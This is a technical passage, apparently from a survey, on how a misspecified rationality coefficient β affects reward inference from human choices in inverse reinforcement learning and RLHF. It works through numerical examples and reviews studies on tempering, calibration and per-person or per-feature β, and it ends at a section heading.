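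Their example is directly analogous to assuming too little noise. The model has an unknown mean and a variance of 1, but the data have variance σ². The credible set extends z/√n on each side of the estimate, where n is the number of observations and z is 1.96 for a 95 percent set, but it needs to extend zσ/√n. If σ = 3, the nominal 95 percent set contains the true mean only 49 percent of the time. More observations don't improve this coverage, because both widths shrink at the same rate. If σ is below 1, the set is wider than it needs to be.

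*Reliable Bayesian Inference in Misspecified Models* (2023) calls a credible set well calibrated if, in the long run, it contains the KL-closest value as often as its stated probability implies. This is a weak standard for reward inference because the KL-closest value can be the wrong reward. In the three-candidate example with β̂ = 5, the KL-closest value is r₀, so a method could meet the standard and still infer that the person doesn't care.

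### Errors that repeat

Everything so far assumed that each mistake is independent of the others. Two kinds of repetition cause different problems.

Suppose r₁ is true, β = 0.5, and a person chooses between A and B each Monday and repeats that choice until Friday. Over ten weeks, six of the ten decisions are mistakes, so the record shows 30 choices of B and 20 of A. A learner that uses the correct β̂ of 0.5 but counts all 50 choices as independent gives odds of 148 to 1 against r₁, but the ten actual decisions justify only 2.7 to 1. If mistakes in different weeks are independent, they average out over a long enough record, but until then the learner is far too confident.

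A persistent mistake is worse. Suppose the person has r₁ but has a false belief about B that leads them to choose it 60 percent of the time. After 100 choices, a learner with β̂ = 0.5 typically gives r₁ a probability of 0.00005. The learner with β̂ = 5 reached the same probability after ten choices. No positive β̂ makes r₁ the more probable reward, because the person keeps choosing B more often, and the learner becomes more certain of the wrong reward as choices accumulate.

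### Raising the likelihood to a power

Statisticians have a general remedy for overconfidence, which is to raise the likelihood to a power η between 0 and 1 before applying Bayes' rule:

P(R|D) ∝ P(D|R)^η × P(R).

The result is a tempered, or generalized, posterior. At η = 1 it is the ordinary posterior, and at η = 0 it is just the prior. At η = 0.5, ten choices count as five. For the person who repeats each Monday's decision all week, η = 1/5 is exactly right, because it reduces five identical likelihood factors to one.

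Tempering can look like another way to lower β̂. With the mirror-image rewards it is: β̂ = 5 with η = 0.1 gives the same posterior as β̂ = 0.5, namely 0.27 for r₁ after the 6–4 record. In general, the two operations give a choice c these weights:

- tempering: exp(ηβ̂r(c)) / [Σ_b exp(β̂r(b))]^η
- lowering β̂ to ηβ̂: exp(ηβ̂r(c)) / Σ_b exp(ηβ̂r(b))

The numerators are the same, but the denominators differ. Each denominator has the same value under r₁ and r₂, so it cancels when those two rewards are compared. It doesn't cancel when one reward's options are further apart in value than the other's. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) noticed the same thing in ordinary regression, where η and the inverse of the noise variance are interchangeable in the exponent but not in the factor in front of it.

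Tempering raises the likelihood to a power, which never changes which reward fits best and only makes evidence accumulate more slowly. When d was free and the learner assumed β̂ = 5, tempering with η = 0.1 leaves the estimate at about 0.1 and widens its standard deviation from 0.04 to 0.13. Lowering β̂ to 0.5 moves the estimate to about 1, the true value. With the three candidates and the 6–4 record, tempering at β̂ = 5 and η = 0.1 gives r₀ a probability of 0.73, while using β̂ = 0.5 gives it 0.38. With more data, the tempered posterior still converges on indifference, while the posterior with β̂ = 0.5 converges on the truth. So if the only problem is an overestimated β, correcting β̂ is better than tempering. Tempering suits cases where the learner counts dependent choices as independent.

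Tempering can also help in less obvious cases. In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, Grünwald and van Ommen (2017) fitted curves to data from a flat line. About half of the points sat exactly at the origin, with no noise, and the rest were scattered around the line. The model assumed equal noise everywhere, much as a learner might assume one β̂ for a driver who is alert in the morning and tired at night. The flat line was among the candidates and was the closest to the true distribution in KL divergence. But as the sample grew, the posterior moved toward increasingly complicated curves that predicted badly. In one run with 100 points, tempering with η of about 0.4 fixed the predictions. The experiments used finite samples, and Grünwald and van Ommen say they have not proved that the failure persists with unlimited data.

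They trace the failure to hypercompression, their term for when an average over many bad candidates assigns the observed data more probability than the best single candidate does. The posterior can then keep its weight on the bad candidates. Hypercompression also makes η hard to choose. The natural Bayesian choice is the η whose averaged predictions best fit each new observation, but those predictions are good even when the candidates are bad, so this tends to pick a value near 1. For each η, their SafeBayes method instead goes through the data in order. At each step it computes the tempered posterior from the earlier observations, scores how badly each candidate predicts the next one, and averages the scores, weighted by posterior probability. It then picks the η with the lowest total. A posterior spread over conflicting candidates scores badly even if their averaged prediction is good.

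In the supplement to the 2017 paper, Grünwald and van Ommen list several limits of this method. The best η depends on the real process that generated the data, which nobody knows, and the proof that SafeBayes finds a suitable value requires restrictive conditions. The chosen η can also change if the same data arrive in a different order. No value of η helps if the prior gives too little probability to the candidates near the best one, or if the KL-closest candidate isn't the one we want. The last problem arises with the person who has a permanent false belief about B. With β̂ = 0.5 and η = 0.1, the learner still becomes 99.995 percent sure of the wrong reward, but typically after 1,000 choices instead of 100.

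## Experiments with a wrongly assumed rationality coefficient

Ghosal and colleagues simulated people whose β and reward they knew, then measured how much a learner lost by assuming a wrong value, β̂. Every candidate reward had the same size, so the learner couldn't rescale the reward to make up for a wrong β̂.

The simulated person moves through a 10-by-10 grid of colored tiles toward a goal in one corner. A reward gives each of the four colors a value, and the four values form a vector of length 1. The learner considers 1,000 such vectors and receives one of three types of feedback:

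- In a demonstration, the person steers through the grid, choosing each move by a softmax over soft Q-values.
- In a comparison, the person says which of two paths is better.
- In an emergency stop, the person watches a planned path and picks the moment to halt it. The probability of stopping at time t is proportional to exp(β × reward collected by t).

After five responses of one type, the learner averages the candidate rewards, weighted by their posterior probability, and plans for the average. Ghosal and colleagues then calculate a normalized regret:

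regret = 1 − (R_inferred − R_random) / (R_true − R_random).

Each R is the true reward earned by one of three policies: the best one for the inferred reward, a random one, or the best one for the true reward. A regret of 0 means the first policy earns as much true reward as the third, and a regret of 1 means it earns no more than the random one.

The experiments compared three learners: a default learner that always assumes a rationality coefficient of β̂ = 1, an oracle that knows the true β, and a learner that first estimates β. When the simulated person was very noisy, the default learner had much higher regret than the other two, which performed about equally. When the person was more consistent than β̂ = 1 implies, the default learner did almost as well as the others.

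Setting β̂ to 1 can be a strong assumption here, even though it may sound like a neutral default. Suppose two colors are worth 0.5 and −0.5 per step, and two paths are identical except for ten steps, which one path spends on the better color and the other on the worse. Their returns differ by 10, so β̂ = 1 implies that a person comparing them would choose the worse path about once in 22,000 tries.

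### Why guessing low did less harm

A simpler problem shows where this asymmetry can come from. Suppose a driver with β = 0.5 puts a weight of 0.8 on time and 0.6 on quiet, so the weight on quiet is 0.75 times the weight on time. The learner sees a very large number of choices, half between roads that differ by one unit of time and half between roads that differ by one unit of quiet. Like the learner in the grid, it considers only weight vectors of length 1.

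| β̂ | Inferred weight on quiet ÷ weight on time |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 (correct) | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.72 |
| 2 | 0.43 |
| 5 | 0.09 |

The driver takes the faster road 60 percent of the time and the quieter road 57 percent of the time. At β̂ = 5, the true weights predict 98 and 95 percent. Smaller weights would fit better, but the learner can't shrink both because the vector's length is fixed. The best fit puts nearly all the weight on time, which predicts the choices about time badly but the choices about quiet quite well. The inferred weights therefore imply that the driver hardly cares about quiet.

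At a very low β̂, every permitted reward predicts nearly random choices. The learner then in effect adds up how much more time the chosen roads saved than the rejected ones, does the same for quiet, and uses the ratio of the two totals as its estimate. Here, the faster road is chosen by a margin of 20 percentage points and the quieter road by 15, which gives the right ratio. The posterior mean used by Ghosal and colleagues behaves similarly for comparisons. As β̂ approaches zero, the mean shrinks but its direction converges, and only the direction affects which path the learner plans.

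Guessing β too low does some harm if the driver is very consistent. With β = 5 and β̂ = 0.1, the estimated ratio is 0.94 instead of 0.75, because the driver almost always takes the better road in both kinds of choice and the vote doesn't show which preference is stronger. The error is small for a β̂ that is 50 times too low.

Underestimating β looks worse if the goal is to recover the reward's numerical values. In an appendix, Ghosal and colleagues measure the squared distance between the inferred and true reward vectors. On this measure, the default learner did worse than the others when it underestimated β, even though its regret was similar. Their explanation is that adding a constant to a reward can leave behavior unchanged. Averaging probably contributes too, because the average of length-1 vectors that point in different directions is shorter than 1. An uncertain learner can therefore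 have the right direction and still be far from the true vector.

### Calibration with known rewards

To estimate β, Ghosal and colleagues tell the person what each color is worth and ask for feedback that fits those values. They do this for four random rewards, with five responses each. Because the reward is known, β is the only unknown, and the learner picks the value that makes the 20 responses most probable:

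β̂ = argmax_β Σ_i [βr(c_i) − log Σ_c exp(βr(c))],

where c_i is the person's i-th response and the inner sum covers everything the person could have chosen at that point. At the best β̂, the Boltzmann model predicts exactly the average return that the person achieved. For example, if the person picks the better of two options 73 percent of the time, and the options always differ by 1, then β̂ = 1.

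The average error in β̂ was 0.054 for demonstrations, 0.06 for comparisons and 0.048 for stops. An error of this size hardly matters if β is 1, but it is about half the true value if β is 0.1.

Calibration can also greatly overestimate β when a person makes no mistakes. If someone answers all 20 calibration questions correctly, the maximum-likelihood estimate β̂ is infinite. A person with β = 3 has a 38 percent chance of doing this when each question offers two options whose rewards differ by 1. A learner that used the infinite estimate directly would treat any later mistake as impossible. A prior on β or an upper limit would prevent this.

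The method also assumes that people are as careful when pursuing assigned points as when pursuing their own goals. Ghosal and colleagues say they chose it for its simplicity, since they wanted to find out whether a good β̂ matters. They add that giving people a known reward may be difficult in some settings, but cite earlier work in which this kind of calibration succeeded with people using a driving simulator.

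### A wrong β̂ can choose the wrong questions

In another set of simulations, the learner chooses which type of feedback to request. It picks the query with the highest expected information gain, meaning the expected KL divergence between its beliefs after the answer and its beliefs before. The learner uses β̂ both to choose the query and to interpret the answer. To separate these effects, Ghosal and colleagues tested all four combinations of a correct or default β̂ at each step.

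In the main test, the simulated person had β = 0.1 for demonstrations, 10 for comparisons and 1 for emergency stops, while the default was 1 for all three. Using the correct β̂ to choose questions made a large difference.

To see how large these errors can be, suppose two candidate rewards rank a pair of options in opposite order, each with a difference of 1 between the options. A single choice then provides about 0.002 bits of information at β = 0.1, 0.16 bits at β = 1 and almost a full bit at β = 10. A learner that assumed β̂ = 1 throughout would overestimate the information from the noisy source by a factor of about 90 and underestimate the information from the reliable one by a factor of six. Underestimating β for comparisons may do little harm once the person has answered, but it can stop the learner from asking for comparisons at all.

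An appendix reports a test in which the default of 10 was too high for all three feedback types. The true values were 1 for demonstrations, 0.5 for comparisons and 0.1 for stops. The learner still asked mostly for demonstrations, the most reliable type, but it overestimated their reliability. In this test, the β̂ used to interpret feedback mattered more than the β̂ used to choose which type to ask for. When the default was too high and comparisons were the most reliable type, the learner needed the correct β̂ for both choosing and interpreting feedback.

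### Why comparisons can be more informative

The best type of feedback to ask for depends on β, even when β is the same for every type. Ghosal and colleagues found that demonstrations were the most informative when β was high, but comparisons were more informative when β was low. The result for low β is surprising at first, because a person giving a demonstration chooses from many more options than a person making a comparison.

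They explain the result with a toy problem, to which we add numbers here. Suppose a driver cares about only one of two features, hills or traffic, and either likes or dislikes it. This gives four equally likely candidate rewards, so identifying the right one takes 2 bits. Of the 44 possible routes, 22 vary only in hilliness, with one very hilly, one very flat, ten slightly hilly and ten slightly flat. The other 22 vary only in traffic, in the same way. If a route varies in the feature the driver cares about, it is worth 1 or −1 when extreme and 0.2 or −0.2 when mild. Every other route is worth 0.1.

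| β | Information from one demonstration | Information from comparing the two extreme hill routes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 bits | 0.24 bits |
| 10 | 1.99 bits | 0.50 bits |

At β = 1, a driver who can take any route picks one of the four extreme routes only 11 percent of the time. The other choices reveal almost nothing, because a mild route is nearly as attractive under one reward as under another. The comparison excludes the mild routes, but its answer is informative only if the driver cares about hills rather than traffic, so it provides at most half a bit on average. At β = 10, a driver who can take any route nearly always picks the best one, which reveals both what they care about and whether they like it.

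Systems that learn from both demonstrations and comparisons often start with demonstrations and use comparisons later for fine-tuning. Ghosal and colleagues argue against following that order automatically. If people are bad at demonstrating, asking them for demonstrations may waste their time.

### The user study

Seven people aged 21 to 58 gave feedback in the same kind of grid. Each received five reward functions in turn and gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each. Ghosal and colleagues deliberately made the demonstrations hard. The grid ran at six steps per second, and if a participant didn't press a key in time, the marker kept moving in its last direction. Participants had unlimited time for the comparisons and could see how many steps each path took on each color.

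The learner tried to infer each of the five rewards after estimating β from the person's feedback on the other four, which gave 35 trials. Compared with β̂ = 1, fitting β lowered regret for demonstrations (p = 0.02) and for active learning with both types of feedback (p = 0.0001). For comparisons, the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.34), and participants' answers were close to optimal.

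The study shows that fitting β can help with real mistakes, which don't have to follow the Boltzmann model. The interface probably made errors depend on one another, since a single missed key press could send the marker several steps the wrong way. But seven people are too few to estimate how much fitting would help in general, and the advantage for demonstrations depends on an interface designed to make them difficult. The p-values may also be too small if the tests treat all 35 trials as independent, as the paper's error bars do, because each person contributed five trials, any two of which share most of their calibration data.

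The experimenters also assigned the rewards that all participants worked toward. This made it possible to measure regret, but the study can't show whether a β̂ fitted this way would carry over to people pursuing their own goals.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Bajgar and colleagues ran a sensitivity test on their method, QVIRL, which approximates the posterior over optimal Q-values and derives the rewards from it. They picked four values of β that produced behavior ranging from random to optimal, then tested every combination of true and assumed β over 30 random seeds with 1, 7 and 15 demonstrations. With little data, the learner did best when it assumed a noisier demonstrator than the real one. With more data, the true β mattered more, though slight underestimation still appeared safer than overestimation.

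This supports the advice of Ghosal and colleagues, but Bajgar and colleagues use a different measure. They report how much more probability the demonstrator gives to the best action than the learner does, averaged over seeds. The learner's probabilities depend on β̂ as well as on its inferred Q-values, so a score can improve even if the inferred reward doesn't. Positive and negative differences can also cancel in the average. The test doesn't show how much reward a person would lose if the learner acted for them.

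A larger mismatch appears in the work of Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026), in *MAVRL*, a method that infers one reward from comparisons, demonstrations, ratings and stops together. In one test, the simulated person gave demonstrations with β = 0.1 while the learner assumed 10. In another, comparisons had a β of 0.01 while the learner assumed 5. A learner that used only these comparisons scored 20 on a grid with sparse rewards, compared with 80 when the comparisons really had β = 5. (A score of 0 matches a random policy, and 100 a nearly optimal one.)

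Most of that drop may have little to do with β̂. At β = 0.01, a person choosing between paths whose average rewards per step differ by 1 picks the better path 50.25 percent of the time, so even a learner with the correct β̂ would learn almost nothing from the test's 64 comparisons. To isolate the effect of β̂, Baur and colleagues would need to give the same noisy data to a learner with the correct β̂.

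The results for combined feedback come closer to this, because they show how well a learner does without demonstrations. The table gives scores for learners with two of the other feedback types. It also gives scores for learners with all four types, where the demonstration is either good or noisy and trusted too much.

| Grid | Two types, no demonstration | Four types, good demonstration | Four types, overtrusted demonstration |
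|---|---|---|---|
| Cliff | 72 to 92 | 100 | 38 |
| Sparse rewards | 71 to 85 | 100 | 50 |
| Trap | 64 to 90 | 95 | 73 |

On the first two grids, a learner would have done better without the bad demonstration, even if it also lost one of the good sources. Baur and colleagues report that these grids used one demonstration, 64 comparisons, 64 ratings and 256 stops. One nearly random demonstration therefore outweighed hundreds of better signals because the learner treated it as nearly perfect. Each score for an overtrusted demonstration averages only ten runs, with standard errors of 9 to 17 points, so the evidence is strongest for the cliff grid, where the gap is largest.

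In other tests, a wrong β̂ mostly rescales the inferred rewards. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) infers the rewards of players in competitive games from 10,000 samples of their behavior. The true temperature, 1/β, was 2. Assuming a temperature of 1, which overestimates β, produced an error almost four times that of a learner that knew the temperature. The method that knows the temperature and the one that estimates it both have an error of about 0.12, and they differ only in how they scale the final answer. Four times 0.12 is close to 0.5, the error from halving a reward vector of length 1. The larger error is therefore probably a matter of scale and need not change which actions look best. On this measure, underestimating β would be worse, because assuming a temperature of 4 would double the vector.

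*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) applies IRL to the actions of language models before and after they reason in writing. Repeating the analysis with several settings of β changed the scale of the inferred values but not the main finding, that the gap between the models' beliefs and actions narrows after reasoning.

### When to guess low

Ghosal and colleagues recommend erring on the side of underestimating β when no accurate estimate is available. This is good advice in the situation they simulated, where the learner has only a few responses, the size of the reward is fixed, and the learner acts on the average of the candidate rewards. A further test in their appendix, with simulated people who were shortsighted as well as noisy, gave a similar result. Lowering the default β from 1 to 0.5 reduced its disadvantage, and raising it to 5 increased it.

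The advice depends on which choices the learner has seen. A learner with a very low β̂ infers that a preference is more important when it comes up in more choices. If the driver in the first table had faced 20 choices about time for each choice about quiet, a learner with β̂ = 0.1 would infer a weight on quiet only about 0.05 times the weight on time, instead of 0.75. Random questions about four interchangeable colors mostly avoid this problem, but records of everyday behavior may not, because people face some choices every day and others once a year.

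Setting β̂ too low can also be a worse mistake than setting it too high when part of the reward has a known scale. In the scenic detour example, a β̂ that is too low can inflate the inferred value of the view without limit.

A cautious learner may learn nothing. *I Know What You Meant* (Jonnavittula and Losey, 2020) proves a similar trade-off for mistakes about which options a person had. In the worst case, a robot that overestimates those options learns the wrong reward, while one that underestimates them learns nothing. Suppose a truck driver avoids a tunnel because the truck doesn't fit. A robot that thinks the driver could have used the tunnel may conclude that the driver dislikes tunnels. If the robot instead wrongly thinks the driver had only one possible road, it learns nothing from the driver's choice. Learning nothing is safer if the robot can wait or ask again, but not if it has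 to act on what it knows.

If a learner uses several kinds of feedback, lowering β̂ for all of them doesn't correct errors in their relative weights. At very low values, the learner weights each response in proportion to the β̂ for its type, so if it assumes the same β̂ for clumsy demonstrations and careful comparisons, it still gives them equal weight per unit of reward. It may also keep requesting the wrong type of feedback. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes lowering β only for some of people's comparisons of language-model outputs, those where a cognitive bias is likely to have affected the answer.

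*Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats β as known, which it calls a common convention, but warns that a wrong value could affect both the inferred reward and how well that reward works in a new setting. It leaves estimating β from the demonstrations to future work.

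## Estimating the noise level from data

Ghosal and colleagues calibrated β by asking people to pursue a reward that the learner already knew. Where that isn't practical, a learner can treat β as a second unknown and infer it from the same choices as the reward:

P(R,β|D) ∝ P(D|R,β) × P(R) × P(β).

Estimating β from the data can correct the false confidence that comes from a wrong β̂. In the earlier example with mirror-image rewards, r₁ favors A, r₂ favors B, and the person chooses B six times and A four times. The learner now starts out considering β = 0.5 and β = 5 equally likely. Someone with β = 5 would almost never split ten choices this way under either reward, so the record favors β = 0.5 by about 840,000 to 1. The learner therefore assigns r₁ a probability of 0.27, the same as if it had known from the start that β was 0.5.

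The method works here because the gap between A and B is 1 under both candidate rewards. If the learner doesn't know the size of the gap, it can infer only the product of β and the gap from the choices. More choices make the estimate of the product more precise, but how the learner divides it between β and the gap depends entirely on its priors. If those priors are flat on a logarithmic scale and allow β to range from 0.1 to 10, β could still be anywhere in that range after a million choices.

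### What fixes the scale

The simplest fix is to normalize the reward, for example by requiring the weight vector to have length 1. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) instead requires the rewards of all state-action pairs to be nonnegative and sum to 1, so that a stated degree of suboptimality has a definite meaning. Normalizing sets the unit of reward but adds no information about the person, so the fitted β still reflects both how much they care and how consistently they choose.

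A known reward component does add information. In the scenic detour example, where the learner knows the cost of a minute but not w, the value of the view, the driver's choices about the 2-minute and 3-minute detours give two equations:

β(w − 2) = 1 and β(w − 3) = 0.5.

Subtracting one from the other gives β = 0.5, and then w = 4, both correct. A learner that had seen only the first detour would have one equation and two unknowns. Even with both detours, the estimate needs a lot of data because it depends on the difference between two noisy percentages. The standard error of β is about 0.3 after 100 choices about each detour, and falls to 0.1 after about 1,000 of each.

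Data from several demonstrators who share one reward also help, but they fix only part of the scale. Suppose we infer β times each reward weight from two drivers' choices, and get 2 for time and 1 for quiet for the first driver, and 0.5 and 0.25 for the second. If both have the same reward, each values time twice as much as quiet, and the first driver's β is four times the second's. The learner still needs a unit, because it can double the reward and halve both βs without changing its predictions, but the ratio between the βs stays the same. If the drivers don't share a reward, and the second instead cares a quarter as much about both time and quiet, the learner will mistake the second driver's weaker preferences for noisier choices.

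Carreno-Medrano, Smith and Kulić (2020), in *Joint Estimation of Expertise and Reward From Human Demonstrations*, tested joint estimation on simulated people steering a robot through zones with different traffic rules. The learner considered six noise levels, equivalent to coefficients from 0.1 to 100 (the paper's β is a temperature, the inverse of the coefficient here), combined with 5 to 20 candidate weight vectors. After 20 demonstrations, a learner that fixed the noise level at a wrong value had about 100 times the regret of one that estimated it. The noise level also took fewer demonstrations to learn than the preferences. Five were usually enough to tell whether a person was an expert, an intermediate or a novice, while the estimated preferences kept improving until about 15.

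The factor of 100 comes from comparing extremes: the wrong noise level always came from a different expertise group than the true one, and the joint learner always had the true combination on its list. When the truth was missing from the list, the joint learner's regret was about six times higher. A second version of the method searches a continuous range instead of a list, but it only puts an upper limit on the sum of the weights. This doesn't fix the scale, because the learner can always shrink the weights and raise the coefficient to match, so the prior on the noise level has to determine it.

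### A coefficient for each demonstrator

If demonstrators differ in skill, a learner can give each one a separate coefficient. Beliaev and Pedarsani (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, also allow each person to misjudge the reward. Person i acts on the weights w + e_i, where w is the true reward that everyone shares and e_i is a personal bias:

P_i(a|s) ∝ exp(β_i Q_i(s,a)), with Q_i the soft Q-values for the weights w + e_i.

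The method fits w by comparing the features of each person's demonstrations with those the model predicts. It adjusts w to reduce the sum of these differences, weighted by β_i, so more consistent people have more influence. It raises β_i when the person's demonstrations earn more of the inferred reward than the model predicts, and lowers it when they earn less.

Behavior reveals only the product β_i(w + e_i) for each person. Beliaev and Pedarsani prove that the true w maximizes the likelihood, but acknowledge that other values do too. If nothing restricts the biases, every w fits equally well, because each e_i can make up the difference. The shared reward could be zero, with each person pursuing a private one. Beliaev and Pedarsani therefore penalize large biases, which pulls w toward what the demonstrators have in common, but this doesn't fix the scale. Doubling every β_i while halving w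 and every e_i shrinks the penalty without changing the predictions.

In the gridworld experiments, five simulated demonstrators provided 40 trajectories each. The learned policy earned on average 30 percent more reward than one from maximum-entropy IRL, which pools the demonstrations as if they came from one expert. Most of this gain came from modeling the biases, and both methods did well when the demonstrators were noisy but had little bias. The biases were drawn at random around zero, so they tended to cancel out across demonstrators. A mistake shared by all five would instead end up in the estimated reward weights, w.

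The other tests measured the learned policy's performance but did not check the reward. In a simulated pole-balancing task where the demonstrators were noisy but unbiased, the policy matched the best demonstrator, while a standard method reached 92 percent of that demonstrator's performance. On two Atari games, the policy scored 17 percent higher than the same standard method after training on a mixture of simulated expert play and recordings of people. But those recordings had different colors and frame rates from the test environment, so the gain may come from discounting mismatched data rather than from modeling human error.

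Giving each person a coefficient β that reflects their skill doesn't guarantee that the inferred reward will be right. Kim and colleagues construct data sets in which some mixture of the demonstrators' behavior is arbitrarily close to optimal and each β is set from the person's stated level of suboptimality. Maximum-entropy IRL can still infer a reward under which the truly best policy falls short of optimal by a fixed amount. They attribute such failures to maximum likelihood, which tends to assign higher reward to frequent behavior, even when it isn't what people should do.

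### Coefficients that vary by state

A driver who is alert in the morning and tired at night needs more than one coefficient. Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, makes β a function of the state:

P(trajectory) ∝ exp(Σ_s β(s)R(s)), with β(s) = b·φ(s) and R(s) = w·φ(s).

The sum runs over the states visited, φ(s) lists the features of state s, and b and w are vectors of weights. The formula is symmetric in b and w, so swapping them doesn't change any prediction. One person's behavior therefore doesn't determine which vector describes what the person wants and which describes where the person is careful. Lerner's solution is to observe several people who share w but each have their own b.

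That works only if the features limit how β can vary. Suppose two drivers choose between fast and slow roads in the morning and between quiet and noisy roads at night. The first driver's choices imply that β times the reward weight is 2 for time and 0.5 for quiet, and the second driver's choices imply 1 for both. Equal weights on time and quiet fit these choices if the first driver has β = 2 in the morning and 0.5 at night, and the second has β = 1 throughout. Weights of 2 on time and 0.5 on quiet fit equally well if the first driver has β = 1 throughout, and the second has β = 0.5 in the morning and 2 at night. If β can take any value for each person in each situation, data from more drivers wouldn't determine which weights are correct.

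There is little evidence for the model. Lerner planned tests on recordings of people playing a cooperative cooking game but didn't run them. The only result comes from a small gridworld, where the learner recovers the parameters from trajectories that the model itself generated.

### Coefficients that vary by reward feature

People can also be careful about one aspect of a task and careless about another in the same moment. Someone teaching a robot arm to carry coffee may concentrate on keeping the cup upright and forget to steer clear of a laptop. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, give each feature its own coefficient:

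P(trajectory) ∝ exp(Σ_i β_i w_i φ_i(trajectory)).

If β_i is near zero, the demonstrations look the same whatever the value of w_i. A person who forgot about the laptop behaves like one who doesn't care about it. More demonstrations of the same kind can't distinguish the two cases, so the robot asks the person.

The learner first looks for features that vary a lot between demonstrations, since people tend to keep a feature steady when they are paying attention to it. It judges whether the variance is high by comparing it with simulations in which a policy either pursues or ignores that feature. It then tells the person, for instance, that it is unsure how to handle the distance to the laptop, and requests new demonstrations. The learner assumes that the coefficient β_i is low for the neglected features and high for the rest before the request, and the reverse afterwards, while the reward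 weights stay the same. If the person now keeps away from the laptop, w_i must be large, and if the distance still varies, the person probably doesn't care about it.

The accuracy of this answer depends on the assumed coefficients. Merker and colleagues use one high value and one low value, both tuned on simulated people rather than estimated from the person's behavior. Suppose the true weight on distance is 1 and the learner assumes β_i rises to 2 after the request. If the person is still distracted and β_i reaches only 1, the learner infers a weight of 0.5.

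In simulation, the robot started with ten demonstrations that neglected one or two of four features and then received up to five more. It generally recovered the reward faster when it asked about the features it had identified as neglected than when it asked about random ones. Height above the table was a partial exception, because demonstrations focused on the other three features could do well on height by accident.

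Merker and colleagues also had 12 people guide a real robot arm by hand. Participants gave new demonstrations with no guidance, after watching the robot carry out its current plan, or after hearing which feature it was unsure about. Performance under the learned reward, measured as a share of the range between the best and worst test trajectories, rose by 2.1 percentage points after the explanation and fell by 1.8 and 1.6 points in the other two conditions. But when the learner used the same coefficients for all features, performance fell by 1.7 points even after the explanation. When it used the feature-specific coefficients in all three conditions, the differences between conditions were no longer statistically significant.

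So most of the benefit seems to come from the learner knowing which feature to weight. The explanation justifies weighting that feature, and participants mostly reported concentrating on the one it named. But the robot always named the correct feature, so the study doesn't test how well it detects neglect in real demonstrations. The study also doesn't test whether the robot can recognize real indifference, because participants had been told that all four features mattered.

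### Adjusting β for cognitive bias

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a reward model on people's comparisons of a language model's outputs and then train the language model to score well on it. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* gives each comparison its own coefficient:

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(t − D))).

Another language model acts as a judge and estimates D, the probability that a cognitive bias influenced the person's answer. The threshold t sets where β starts to drop, and k sets how sharply. β is near 1 for comparisons that look unbiased and near 0 for those that look biased.

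The judge scores the answer a person chose as well as the question. The Linda problem, for example, describes an outspoken former philosophy student and asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most people pick the second, which can't be more probable than the first. This method gives their comparisons a low β and keeps a high β for the comparisons of people who pick the first.

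This lets the method overrule a majority. Suppose three of every four people prefer the biased response. With the same positive β for everyone, the reward model always scores the biased response higher. With different coefficients, the correct response scores higher if its β is more than three times that of the biased response. If the judge gives D = 0.8 to the biased choice and 0.2 to the correct one, and t = 0.5, the ratio is 4.5 with k = 5, which is enough, but only 1.8 with k = 2.

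When β depends on the answer, the formula no longer describes how a person chooses, because the probabilities of the two answers can add up to more than 1. With k = 5 and a reward difference of 1, for example, the correct answer gets a probability of 0.69 and the biased answer gets 0.45. The method is better understood as a way of weighting evidence.

The main test used about 29,000 multiple-choice cases covering 29 biases, with simulated labels that preferred the biased answer three times out of four. Before training, the language model chose the correct answer 42.4 percent of the time. Training with a fixed or random β reduced this to about 2 percent, while training with the adjusted β raised it to 67.6 percent. When the labels were biased five times out of six, training with the adjusted β still reached 53.5 percent. Performance on a general test of truthfulness didn't change significantly.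 On a smaller data set of 205 questions, the adjusted β had a similar advantage over fixed values, but the improvement over the untrained model wasn't significant on the 21 test questions.

The gain in accuracy depended heavily on how well the judge recognized each bias. Compared with a fixed β, accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points for the 21 biases that the judge recognized more than 85 percent of the time, but by at most one point for the four that it recognized less than 55 percent of the time. The researchers also helped the judge by using 20 labeled examples per bias to reverse its scores where it was consistently wrong, and they chose k and t using examples with known correct answers. No human annotators took part. The questions had an intended answer, whereas many comparisons in RLHF concern tone or taste, where a judge could dismiss a preference as a bias.

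### A low β as a warning

The estimate of β is sometimes low because the true reward isn't among the candidates. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a person who pushes a robot arm down to bring the cup it is carrying closer to the table. If no candidate reward includes distance from the table, a learner with a fixed β̂ must still treat the push as evidence about something else, such as how close the arm should be to the person.

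Their learner instead keeps a joint belief about the reward and β. Suppose there are 100 possible paths, and each candidate reward gives a value of 1 to one favorite path and 0 to the rest. The person then pushes the arm onto a path that isn't any candidate's favorite. Whichever candidate is true, the probability of that push is about 1 in 22,000 at β = 10 and 1 in 100 at β = 0.1, so a single push shifts the odds toward β = 0.1 by a factor of about 220. At β = 0.1, later pushes hardly affect which reward the learner favors, so it mostly stops learning from input it can't explain. It could also tell the person that it doesn't understand the input.

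Bobu and colleagues build on earlier work on predicting pedestrians, including *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018). In that paper, the robot lowers β, its confidence in its model of a pedestrian, when the pedestrian's movements are improbable under the model. A lower β spreads the predictions over more possible paths, which gives the robot a reason to keep more distance.

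A low β can come from a clumsy person whose goal is among the learner's candidate rewards or from a skilled person whose goal is not, so it doesn't identify the cause. A high β doesn't prove that the model is good either. Bobu and colleagues warn that with a richer set of candidates, some wrong reward will often explain a given push fairly well, and the learner will treat the remaining mismatch as slight noise. It takes many varied pushes to show that no single reward explains them all. Their own experiments covered motion planning with small sets of features, where this problem is least severe.

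### What a flexible β costs

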